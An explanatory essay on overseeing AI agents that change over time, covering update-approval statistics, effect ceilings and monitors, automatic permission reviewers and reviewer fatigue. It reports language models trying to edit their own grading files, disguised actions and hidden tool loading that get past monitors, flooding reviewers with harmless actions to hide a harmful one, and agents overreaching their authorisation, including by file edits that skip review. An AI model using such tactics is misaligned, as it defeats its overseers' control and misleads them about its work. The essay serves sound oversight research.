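| Update 10 | 120 | 8 more: approve | 80 more: reject |

If the shop compares each version with the previous one, it approves all ten updates and the error rate triples to 3%. The agent then pays 60 wrong refunds a day instead of 20, which costs an extra $2,000 a day at $50 each. If the shop compares each version with the original, it rejects the second update and the error rate stays at 1.2%.

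If the shop compares new versions only with the original, it could lose the gains from a good update. After an update reduces errors from 40 to 20, for example, a later version could make up to 52 and still pass. To prevent that, the shop should compare each new version with every version it has approved. The limit would then be 32 errors, 12 more than the best version made.

The shop also needs an absolute limit on errors. After the shop cut its return period, the original agent would get about 9% of claims wrong under the new policy, or 360 out of 4,000, so a version with 300 errors would look like an improvement by comparison. AEGIS, the set of triggers for medical AI, avoids this problem by having a fixed minimum standard as well as a comparison with the first approved version.

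### Approval as a series of tests

A test measures each version with some random error, so approvers will sometimes accept a harmful update by chance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats advance approval as a long series of such tests. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that proposes 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

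Under their definition, an acceptable update must improve at least one measure, such as sensitivity or specificity, and worsen the others by no more than a set margin. With a margin of five points, an update that loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity is acceptable. A second update that gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity is also acceptable, but together the two leave the system 1.25 points worse on each measure. A refund agent could get worse in the same way if it became a little too generous one week and a little too strict the next.

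Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. They propose two error rates for an approval policy to control. The first is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window. Their simulations limited this number to 0.2 per window of 15 steps, with one proposal at each step. Spread evenly across the window, that limit allows about a 1.3% chance of approving each harmful proposal, instead of the usual 5%.

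The second error rate lets a manufacturer earn more room by making real improvements. A version becomes a new benchmark when tests show that it is better than the last benchmark on every measure. The policy then limits the ratio

$$\frac{\text{expected bad approvals}}{\text{expected value of }(1 + \text{new benchmarks})}$$

With a limit of 0.2, the policy allows an average of 0.2 bad approvals if there are no new benchmarks and 0.8 if there are three. A second ratio limits mistaken benchmarks in the same way. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could otherwise raise its allowance by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

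To stay within these limits, the policy gives each proposal a share of the permitted error and recovers it once the proposal leaves the window. It tests the proposal against the oldest approved version first, then newer ones, and stops at the first failure. A version that has drifted too far from the original therefore fails, even if it closely resembles the latest one.

The researchers compared several policies on simulated medical software, running each simulation 50 times. The table gives the software's sensitivity in three of the simulations. In the first, the manufacturer kept proposing the kind of trade-off described above, so its versions slowly got worse. In the second, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. In the third, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing set of data.

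| Policy | Slow decline (at the end) | Improvement, then ups and downs (at the end) | Growing data (average over the run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions and limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

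Comparing with the last approved version led to a loss of about seven points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original prevented that loss, but in the second simulation it lost about five points of improvement that stricter policies kept. The policy that limited bad approvals came close to the best result in both simulations, and the policy based on benchmarks performed almost identically.

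That protection slows good updates. In the third simulation, approving every update gave an average sensitivity almost ten points higher than limiting bad approvals, because patients got better versions sooner. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity. Someone who expects mostly good updates might accept more risk to get them quickly, but a regulator has reason to be careful. Feng and colleagues point out that manufacturers have sometimes changed products without improving them, to extend patents or make it harder for competitors to compare their own products.

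The researchers also admit that their two policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. The refund agent changes every week, so two years would mean about 100 updates between reviews, and the shop would probably want a review every few months.

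### When the best version keeps changing

These policies assume that a version that is better than another today will still be better next month. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when the ranking keeps changing by simulating a manufacturer whose proposals were worse on average than the version in use but looked better at certain times. Under the policy that limited bad approvals, sensitivity ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% when the original was left alone. An online shop could face a similar problem if the memories its agent formed in December worked well for Christmas gifts but badly for everything else.

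Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, developed a method for data that shift over time. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing. Each strategy has a weight that falls when the versions it selected perform badly, and the software combines those versions according to the weights. The software can also abstain from answering, for a fixed penalty, and does so more often when every strategy does badly.

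Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the average loss never exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin. The proof requires that the data change by only a limited amount from one period to the next, and that staff can obtain correct answers for a random sample in every period. In simulations with four patterns of change, a version of the method that chose among 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy each time. That best strategy differed between patterns, so nobody could have safely picked it in advance.

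Feng also tried the method on records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, using a model that predicted deaths in hospital. Over ten years, a locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update lowered the average loss to 0.075. Feng's method gradually learned to approve updates readily and kept the average at about 0.08. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital had randomly shifted the dates within a year, which probably made the changes look smoother than they were. In a test on ten years of Yelp reviews, a locked model that predicted star ratings from the text saw its average error grow from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. Repeated statistical tests worked best there, and Feng's method was almost as good.

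For the refund agent, abstaining would mean sending a claim to a clerk, at $2 a review. In the simulations, Feng set the margin at 60% of the cost of abstaining. With the same margin, the shop would be guaranteed an average loss of no more than $3.20 a claim. At $50 for each wrong refund, that allows an error rate of up to 6.4%, more than six times the rate the shop approved. The guarantee would protect the shop from a collapse in the agent's accuracy, but the shop would need a much stricter limit to prevent a slow decline.

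## The case for limits that learning cannot move

Any test in a change plan will sometimes pass a harmful update. Supporters of fixed limits want to bound the damage when that happens. Some would lock the system at approval and treat any changed version as a new system that needs its own approval. Others would let the agent keep learning under an effect ceiling, a limit on what it may do that only a new human grant can raise.

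### Locking the system at approval

Regulators usually lock medical AI. The FDA defines a locked algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input, as *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* explains. Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. China does not allow a device to learn while in use and normally requires a new submission for a change to its algorithm, as Liu and Yu (2026) describe in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

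The FAA, the American aviation regulator, similarly wants separate safety methods for "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile.

When an agent is locked, the evidence behind its approval still describes the system in use. If the shop made its refund agent's memory read-only, the agent could never turn the case of the lost receipt into a rule, because it couldn't save the note. But an agent built on a language model is hard to lock completely. It may decide the same claim differently on different runs, and the vendor may replace the model.

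A locked system can also become outdated. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* argues that locking an algorithm doesn't in itself make it safer, since one trained on old data can do more harm than one that adapts. The decline can be hard to see from outside. The FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but Afdideh and colleagues point out that its adverse event database can't capture gradual deterioration, because such deterioration isn't a reportable event.

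Supporters can reply that locking only stops the agent from changing itself, so the owner can still update it and have it approved again. How well this works depends on how long approval takes. When the shop cut its return period, the agent began to pay about 160 extra wrong refunds a day, at a cost of $8,000. If the shop can correct the instructions and retest the agent by the next morning, locking costs it little. A medical manufacturer may have to wait much longer for approval.

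### A ceiling above an agent that learns

Some medical devices already learn under fixed limits. In May 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared the iLet, software that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. It starts from the user's weight, adapts continually to that person's needs, and calculates a dose every five minutes from glucose sensor readings. It can't deliver more than 11.5 units an hour of background insulin, 3 units for an automatic sensor-based correction, or 30 units for any single dose.

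In a 13-week randomized trial described in *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, artificial pancreas users' average blood sugar fell compared with usual care. They spent more time in the healthy range and no more time below it. The trial shows that a device can learn usefully under fixed limits, but not how much the limits contributed to safety.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, offer a general model for AI agents. They separate three questions that people often treat as one:

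- Has the agent or its task changed in a way that matters for this permission?
- If the permission is still valid, what may the agent do now?
- What may the agent never do, whatever evidence it gathers?

To answer them, the owner fixes three things when granting a permission. The first is the effect ceiling, B, which is the set of all effects the agent could ever have under that permission. The second is the active permission, P, which is the part of B that the agent may use now. The third is a list of the kinds of change after which the permission remains valid.

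As the agent works, the software that runs it may propose a larger or smaller active permission. A monitor outside the agent's control then removes anything beyond the ceiling:

$$P_t = P_t^{\text{proposed}} \cap B$$

For an amount of money, the limit is the smaller of the proposal and the ceiling. If the refund agent's ceiling is $120,000 a day, a proposal of $80,000 gives a limit of $80,000, and a proposal of $140,000 gives a limit of $120,000.

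The active permission can shrink at any time without evidence. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump works similarly. If it receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than a preprogrammed background rate until a valid reading arrives, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Under Zhang and Zhang's model, an agent's permission can grow only if the evidence meets a condition the owner set in the grant. The same applies if the agent trades one kind of effect for another.

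The monitor trims any proposal that exceeds the ceiling, and nobody has to step in. But if a change isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the permission before the agent's next protected action, however small, and a person must decide whether to grant a new permission.

### Why no change can carry the agent past the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, no change in an agent can take its effects beyond the ceilings its user has granted. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor understands action a to be requesting, and Eff(S, a) the effects the action really has when the agent is in state S. For every action the monitor allows,

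$$\text{Eff}(S_t, a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a) \subseteq P_t \subseteq B$$

The monitor allows only requests that fall within the active permission, which never extends beyond the ceiling. The real effects are no larger than the request, so they stay within the ceiling too. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so even a completely mistaken lesson can't break it, but it does depend on four assumptions.

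- **Every protected effect passes through the monitor.** Knight Capital's account limit failed because it wasn't linked to the router.
- **The request covers everything the action will do.** If the refund agent's software reports a $50 payment, the customer must not receive $500.
- **Permission passed to a helper stays within the ceiling.** An agent can't escape its limits by handing work to another agent.
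- **The agent can't alter the monitor or the limits.** The refund agent must not have access to the file that holds its daily maximum.

A longer version of the proof traces each helper's permission back to a ceiling that the user granted. It also requires each action to fall under a single permission. Otherwise an agent could combine two narrow permissions to justify an action that neither allows.

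The assumption about requests is the hardest to meet, because a change elsewhere can alter what a familiar action does. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a coding agent may run tests but may not use the network. Its software loads a network tool without notifying the monitor, and the test program starts sending its results to an outside server. The monitor detects only an ordinary test and allows it every time.

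Double-strength insulin would create the same problem for the iLet. The pump measures insulin by volume, so a 3-unit dose would contain 6 units. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* tells users to erase everything the device has learned before they switch, and then enter half their body weight. This corrects the starting dose, but the fixed maximums would still allow twice as much insulin as before.

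In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem and test how easily disguised actions get past a monitor. They made 32 attempts at forbidden actions, such as changing a protected file through a link with a harmless name. A filter that looked at names and stated intentions let 75% through. A monitor that worked out which file each action would reach let 25% through, and one that also checked which file the program opened as it ran stopped every attempt. The tests covered a limited set of file operations, and they acknowledge that no monitor can reliably predict the effects of every possible program.

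The shop has an easier task. If all the refund agent's payments go through one payment system, the monitor can read the amount and the recipient there without having to predict what a program will do.

### Which changes a permission survives

The list of permitted changes has to be neither too strict nor too loose. If the shop cancelled the permission after every change to the agent, the agent would lose it each time it saved a note. If the shop cancelled it only when the agent gained a new tool, the agent could keep its permission after the vendor replaced its model. Zhang and Zhang describe six kinds of change and a typical response to each, which the shop could apply as follows.

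| What changes | Example in the refund agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions, skills or memory | The agent saves a week's notes on refund claims | Continue if the notes pass the shop's test |
| Tools and access | An engineer connects the store-credit tool | Suspend payments until the finance director grants a new permission |
| Helpers | The agent passes lost-parcel claims to a second agent | Let the helper pay only those claims, from a share of the first agent's limit |
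| Phase of the task | The agent finishes checking a claim and begins to pay it | Allow the payment only after the check is complete |
| Trusted content | The agent saves a rule it found in a customer's email | Record the source, and have a person review the rule before a large payment relies on it |
| Safeguards | The agent gains access to its own spending limits | Stop payments until someone outside the agent's control has restored the safeguard |

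A change can belong to more than one row, such as when the agent turns a customer's email into a saved instruction. A phase change is easy to miss because the agent stays the same. A coding agent that moves from testing its work to publishing it keeps the same model, memory and tools, but its next action may be much harder to undo.

Memory is the hardest case for a learning agent. If the shop's list allows "new memories", the agent keeps its permission after saving harmful memories as well as useful ones. Zhang and Zhang suggest asking whether the new content can influence a later protected action. A customer's message that the agent reads once may not matter, but a rule that the agent saves and reuses does. The shop still can't tell from the list whether the rule is good, so it also needs its change plan's test on old claims.

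The store-credit tool shows why the list and the ceiling have to be separate. After an engineer connects the tool, the agent's next payment might be a $20 refund, far below every limit. The monitor suspends the agent anyway, because the finance director never considered an agent that could issue credit. Clerks must then handle all 2,000 claims a day until the director grants a new permission, so the shop should arrange the permission before connecting the tool.

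### Why the agent's own record can't raise the ceiling

The shop could set the ceiling at $120,000 a day but start the agent with an active limit of $60,000. At $50 a refund, the agent would pay about 1,200 claims a day and leave 800 to clerks, who would need 40 hours to handle them. Over ten days, staff audit 2,000 of the agent's refunds, chosen at random. If 30 or fewer are wrong, the active limit rises by $20,000. An agent with the approved error rate of 1% passes about 99% of the time, and one with a 2% rate passes about 6% of the time.

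A good agent would reach the ceiling after three audits, or 30 days. If an audit fails, the software can cut the limit back to $60,000 immediately. Raising the limit above $120,000 requires a new grant from the finance director, no matter how many audits the agent passes.

Staff should do the audits because an agent may be able to influence evidence it helps to produce. Qin and colleagues gave two small language models coding tasks and repeatedly told them their work was still failing. Without a gate, one model tried to change the files that graded it in 27% of runs, and the other in 31%. On each model's hardest task, this happened in all 12 runs. The attempts never produced a passing result, and the models were far weaker than today's best. Still, an agent that can edit its own test can't provide independent evidence that it deserves more freedom.

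If the refund agent's limit rose with customer satisfaction, the agent could also inflate its record without touching any files. The shop would then have to assume from the first day that the agent might reach $120,000, whatever its current limit, or go higher if there were no ceiling.

An independent audit makes the lower limit binding, because the agent can't go above $60,000 until the auditors approve an increase. This works only if the auditors don't rely on the agent's own summary of each claim.

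Zhang and Zhang don't object to using an agent's own results to adjust its active permission, because misleading results can't raise it above the ceiling the owner already accepted. But they warn that permissions tend to rise and stay high, because evidence that once justified an increase doesn't expire. They propose removing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set time. For example, if the refund agent pays no more than $100,000 on any day for a month, its limit could fall back to $100,000. This reduces the likely damage from a sudden failure, although the agent could earn the higher limit again.

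### The harm a ceiling still allows

Critics object that an agent can do a lot of damage without reaching its ceiling. At its approved error rate, the refund agent pays about $1,000 a day in wrong refunds. A ceiling of $120,000 would allow 120 times as much. It also would not have stopped the $9,000 a day in wrong refunds after the return period changed, because the total paid out stayed the same.

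The iLet's limits leave a similar gap. At setup, the device estimates that a 70-kilogram person needs about 42 units of insulin a day. At the maximum background rate, it could deliver that amount in less than four hours. The limits prevent the largest overdoses, but the user's safety depends mainly on the sensor and the software's response to it.

Actions that are harmless separately can also do harm together. An agent allowed to read customers' bank details and send emails could email one customer's details to another. Zhang and Zhang say that their theorem doesn't cover this, because it limits each effect and doesn't track where information goes. The system that Qin and colleagues propose treats the flow of secret data into a message as a separate effect, so the owner can forbid it even if both actions are allowed.

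A similar problem can arise when several permitted changes combine. Adding software and editing a setting may each be on the list, but together they may open a connection to the internet. Zhang and Zhang consider this the main unsolved problem in their model.

Supporters reply that a ceiling is meant to limit the worst case, while audits and alarms deal with ordinary errors. The ceiling also limits how much the shop can lose before staff act on an alarm. The cumulative sum takes about five days to detect a doubling of the error rate, and the agent can't pay out more than $600,000 in that time. The shop needs a shorter-term limit for sudden failures, since an agent could spend a whole day's allowance in a few minutes. An hourly ceiling of $15,000 would leave room for busy hours and give staff time to respond.

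### When the ceiling is too low

A low ceiling can stop useful work. If claims double after Christmas to 4,000 a day, worth $200,000 in total, the agent must stop at $120,000. Clerks would then need 80 hours a day to handle the remaining 1,600 claims. A ceiling can also prevent the agent from using what it has learned. If it finds that customers with damaged goods prefer replacements to refunds, it still can't send replacements unless the ceiling covers them.

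The shop could ask the finance director for a new grant each time, but frequent requests would bring back the burden the ceiling was supposed to remove. Planning for foreseeable needs would be better. The director could grant a $240,000 ceiling that covers the first three weeks of January and then expires. The shop could also include replacements in the ceiling but leave them out of the active permission until staff have tested them. But every addition to the ceiling increases the damage the agent might do if the other safeguards fail.

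Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing a ceiling. They also haven't measured how often harmless changes would suspend an agent, or how often its owner would have to grant permission again. Qin and colleagues provide a little evidence about lost work. On one coding task, a model found the proper solution in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. But their gate blocked actions the task didn't require, such as tampering with tests and reading secrets, so the result is weak evidence about a spending limit that sometimes blocks valid refunds.

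## Do people catch what approval requests show them?

A finance director who gets frequent requests to raise an agent's ceiling may stop reading them closely, and the ceiling then does little to protect the shop in practice. Approval gates also depend on attention, since a gate stops a wrong refund only if the reviewer notices the mistake. People who want a reviewer at every gate think reviewers usually will notice, while those who want to involve a person only rarely expect approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Some in the second group would give most of the checking to an automatic reviewer, a separate model that judges each proposed action in place of a person.

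### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two kinds of reviewer on the same commands in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

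The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 (89%).

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automatic reviewer would have stopped only six more commands.

Testers did worse as requests accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

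The refund agent's $200 approval limit was based on the assumption that a $2 review catches every error. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, and 1% of refunds were wrong, a review would pay for itself only on refunds above about $1,470.

The shop's reviewers may well do better than the testers did. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake had no consequences for them, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, some of the drop reflects their habits rather than fatigue. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

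Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. In a blog post about the study, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests lead people to approve without thinking, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the automatic reviewer. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks on agents.

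### What users approve in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review requests, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% if only one request in 100 deserved refusal.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan usually describes a whole approach, which a user may dislike for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, people evidently engage more with a proposal they can compare with their own intentions than with a single command.

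Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people may be reluctant to admit.

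Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the worst action in each. In this sample, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

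Nobody assigned these users to a mode, so people working on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. They fit the experiment's result but are weaker evidence.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the automatic reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review, and edit files inside the project folder because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the reviewer unless the user has a narrow rule that allows them. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would allow almost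 any action.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter, instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about the same evidence before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real and invented actions.

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
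| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more harm through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving something, and hostile text in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer may not know what an action affects. If the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't see whose job that is.

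Cursor's automatic reviewer, by contrast, can open files before deciding. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, explains that this is because a command to run a script doesn't show what the script contains. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if no user is present. This is a metric-based trigger, and false blocks would rarely set it off. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million harmless actions if the blocks were independent, and twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. When the trigger fires, the agent is probably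 persisting with something risky, or the reviewer keeps wrongly blocking one kind of work.

The trigger counts blocks, so harmful actions that the reviewer allows don't set it off. When it does go off, decisions return to a person who may have approved nothing for hours. That person should be less tired than someone who has just answered 50 requests, but even the freshest testers in the August experiment missed most of the dangerous commands.

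Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

### Why a stress test found far more misses

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were clear about the goal but vague about the limits, such as which files to clean up or which jobs to cancel. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

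Part of the difference comes from actions the reviewer never saw. When Claude couldn't find the expected command, it often edited a file to get the same effect, and auto mode allows edits inside the project without review. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. But the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions among the 160 it did check.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the requests themselves. The 52 overreaching actions that Anthropic used came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so they were probably easier to recognise. Ji and colleagues chose cases where allowed and forbidden targets looked alike, and they describe the gap between 17% and 81% as a difference in workload rather than a contradiction.

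Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 requests to find out what the reviewers were missing. They tested newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The automatic reviewers approved 54% of the unauthorized actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

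Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of the agent's tools. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's files, but the request didn't include this rule. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the action. When the researchers added the rule to the request, the reviewer blocked the same action.

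Adding such rules to every request cut the miss rates to between 8% and 26%, down from between 67% and 92% on a repeat of the original test. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to stronger models didn't consistently help. Stating the rules helped the agents even more than their reviewers. In 384 new runs with them, no agent proposed an unauthorized action.

The researchers took these rules from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. Real users will forget some. If the shop's manager tells the refund agent to "refund customers affected by the storm" but means only those whose parcels never arrived, an automatic reviewer has no way to detect the exception. Even a stated rule doesn't always determine what the reviewer approves. In one set of runs, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorization from the user but approved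 16 of them, mostly because the effects looked small or reversible.

### When the reviewer knows what the user meant

Users know what they meant by a request, which should give them an advantage over an automatic reviewer when they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The August experiment gave testers little chance to use this advantage, because its commands were dangerous regardless of what the user wanted.

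*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people block an AI agent's overreach. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who were asked to approve or block each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

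That is far better than 13.6%, but the conditions were easier. There were only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third of them were overreach. Participants seemed to judge actions by how harmful they looked. In this group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

For another group, an automatic reviewer allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach cases, so sending people the right cases doesn't guarantee that they will decide them well.

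### Approving less and interrupting more

People may supervise well in other ways even if they are poor at judging single requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

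Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, with new users checking each action beforehand and so having little need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

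The data support the first half of that argument better than the second, because users don't interrupt only to correct mistakes. In a sample of interruptions that Claude classified by reason, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

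Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test code and correct it before release. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, warns that a small mistake can spread quickly because agents work fast and across many systems. The February data give little reason to replace prior approval with supervision for actions that people can seldom undo, such as refunds.

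### A model of a reviewer who tires

If attention runs out, sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a mathematical model published in June. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold θ go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer, whose reliability depends on the number of requests so far, ℓ:

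$$r(\ell) = \max\big(r_{\min},\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big), \qquad r_{\min} = 0.2$$

The reviewer catches everything for the first C requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, for example, reliability is 50% at the 50th request and reaches its 20% minimum at the 65th.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. Written as an equation, the share of dangerous actions that get through is

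$$D(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\left[M(\theta) + \sum_{i \in E(\theta)} \big(1 - r(\ell_i)\big)\right]$$

where N is the number of dangerous actions, M is the number that the guard allows by itself, and E is the set that it sends to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold reduces M, but it also lengthens the queue and makes the reviewer less reliable.

Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. A language model scored the ambiguous ones.

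| Requests before fatigue, C | Share sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Danger that gets through at that setting | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks when the reviewer sees roughly two-thirds of the actions. If the reviewer didn't tire, the guard would send almost all of them, because Turan sets the penalty for allowing a forbidden action at 50 times the penalty for an unnecessary request.

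An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. Suppose C is 25 and the attacker adds 50 harmless actions. A guard that sends 88% of them to the reviewer uses up the reviewer's attention, and the harmful action gets through about 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% doesn't use up the reviewer's attention until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

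The peak exists only if the guard can tell risky actions from safe ones. Suppose a refund reviewer starts each day fresh and begins to tire after 50 requests. If the reviewer checks all 2,000 of the day's refunds, the equation gives an average reliability of 23%, enough to catch four or five of the 20 wrong ones. If the shop's software instead picks out 100 suspicious refunds that include ten of the wrong ones, checking only those gives an average reliability of 76% and catches seven or eight. But if the software picks 100 at random, they will include only one wrong refund on average, so checking all 2,000 would catch more.

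Turan's results come from a simulation, not a study of people. Turan assumes that reviewers tire, so the simulation can't be evidence that they do. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. Turan says that the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts and that only the shape of the curve matters. Turan proposes measuring r(ℓ) with real reviewers next.

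### Fewer requests, fuller requests and better trials

Sending people fewer requests may not be enough to remedy fatigue. In Yan's experiment, a third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. Yet these participants approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among participants who were asked to approve every action.

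That comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw requests for it. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that people who get fewer requests automatically read them better.

Reviewers may also need better information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything.

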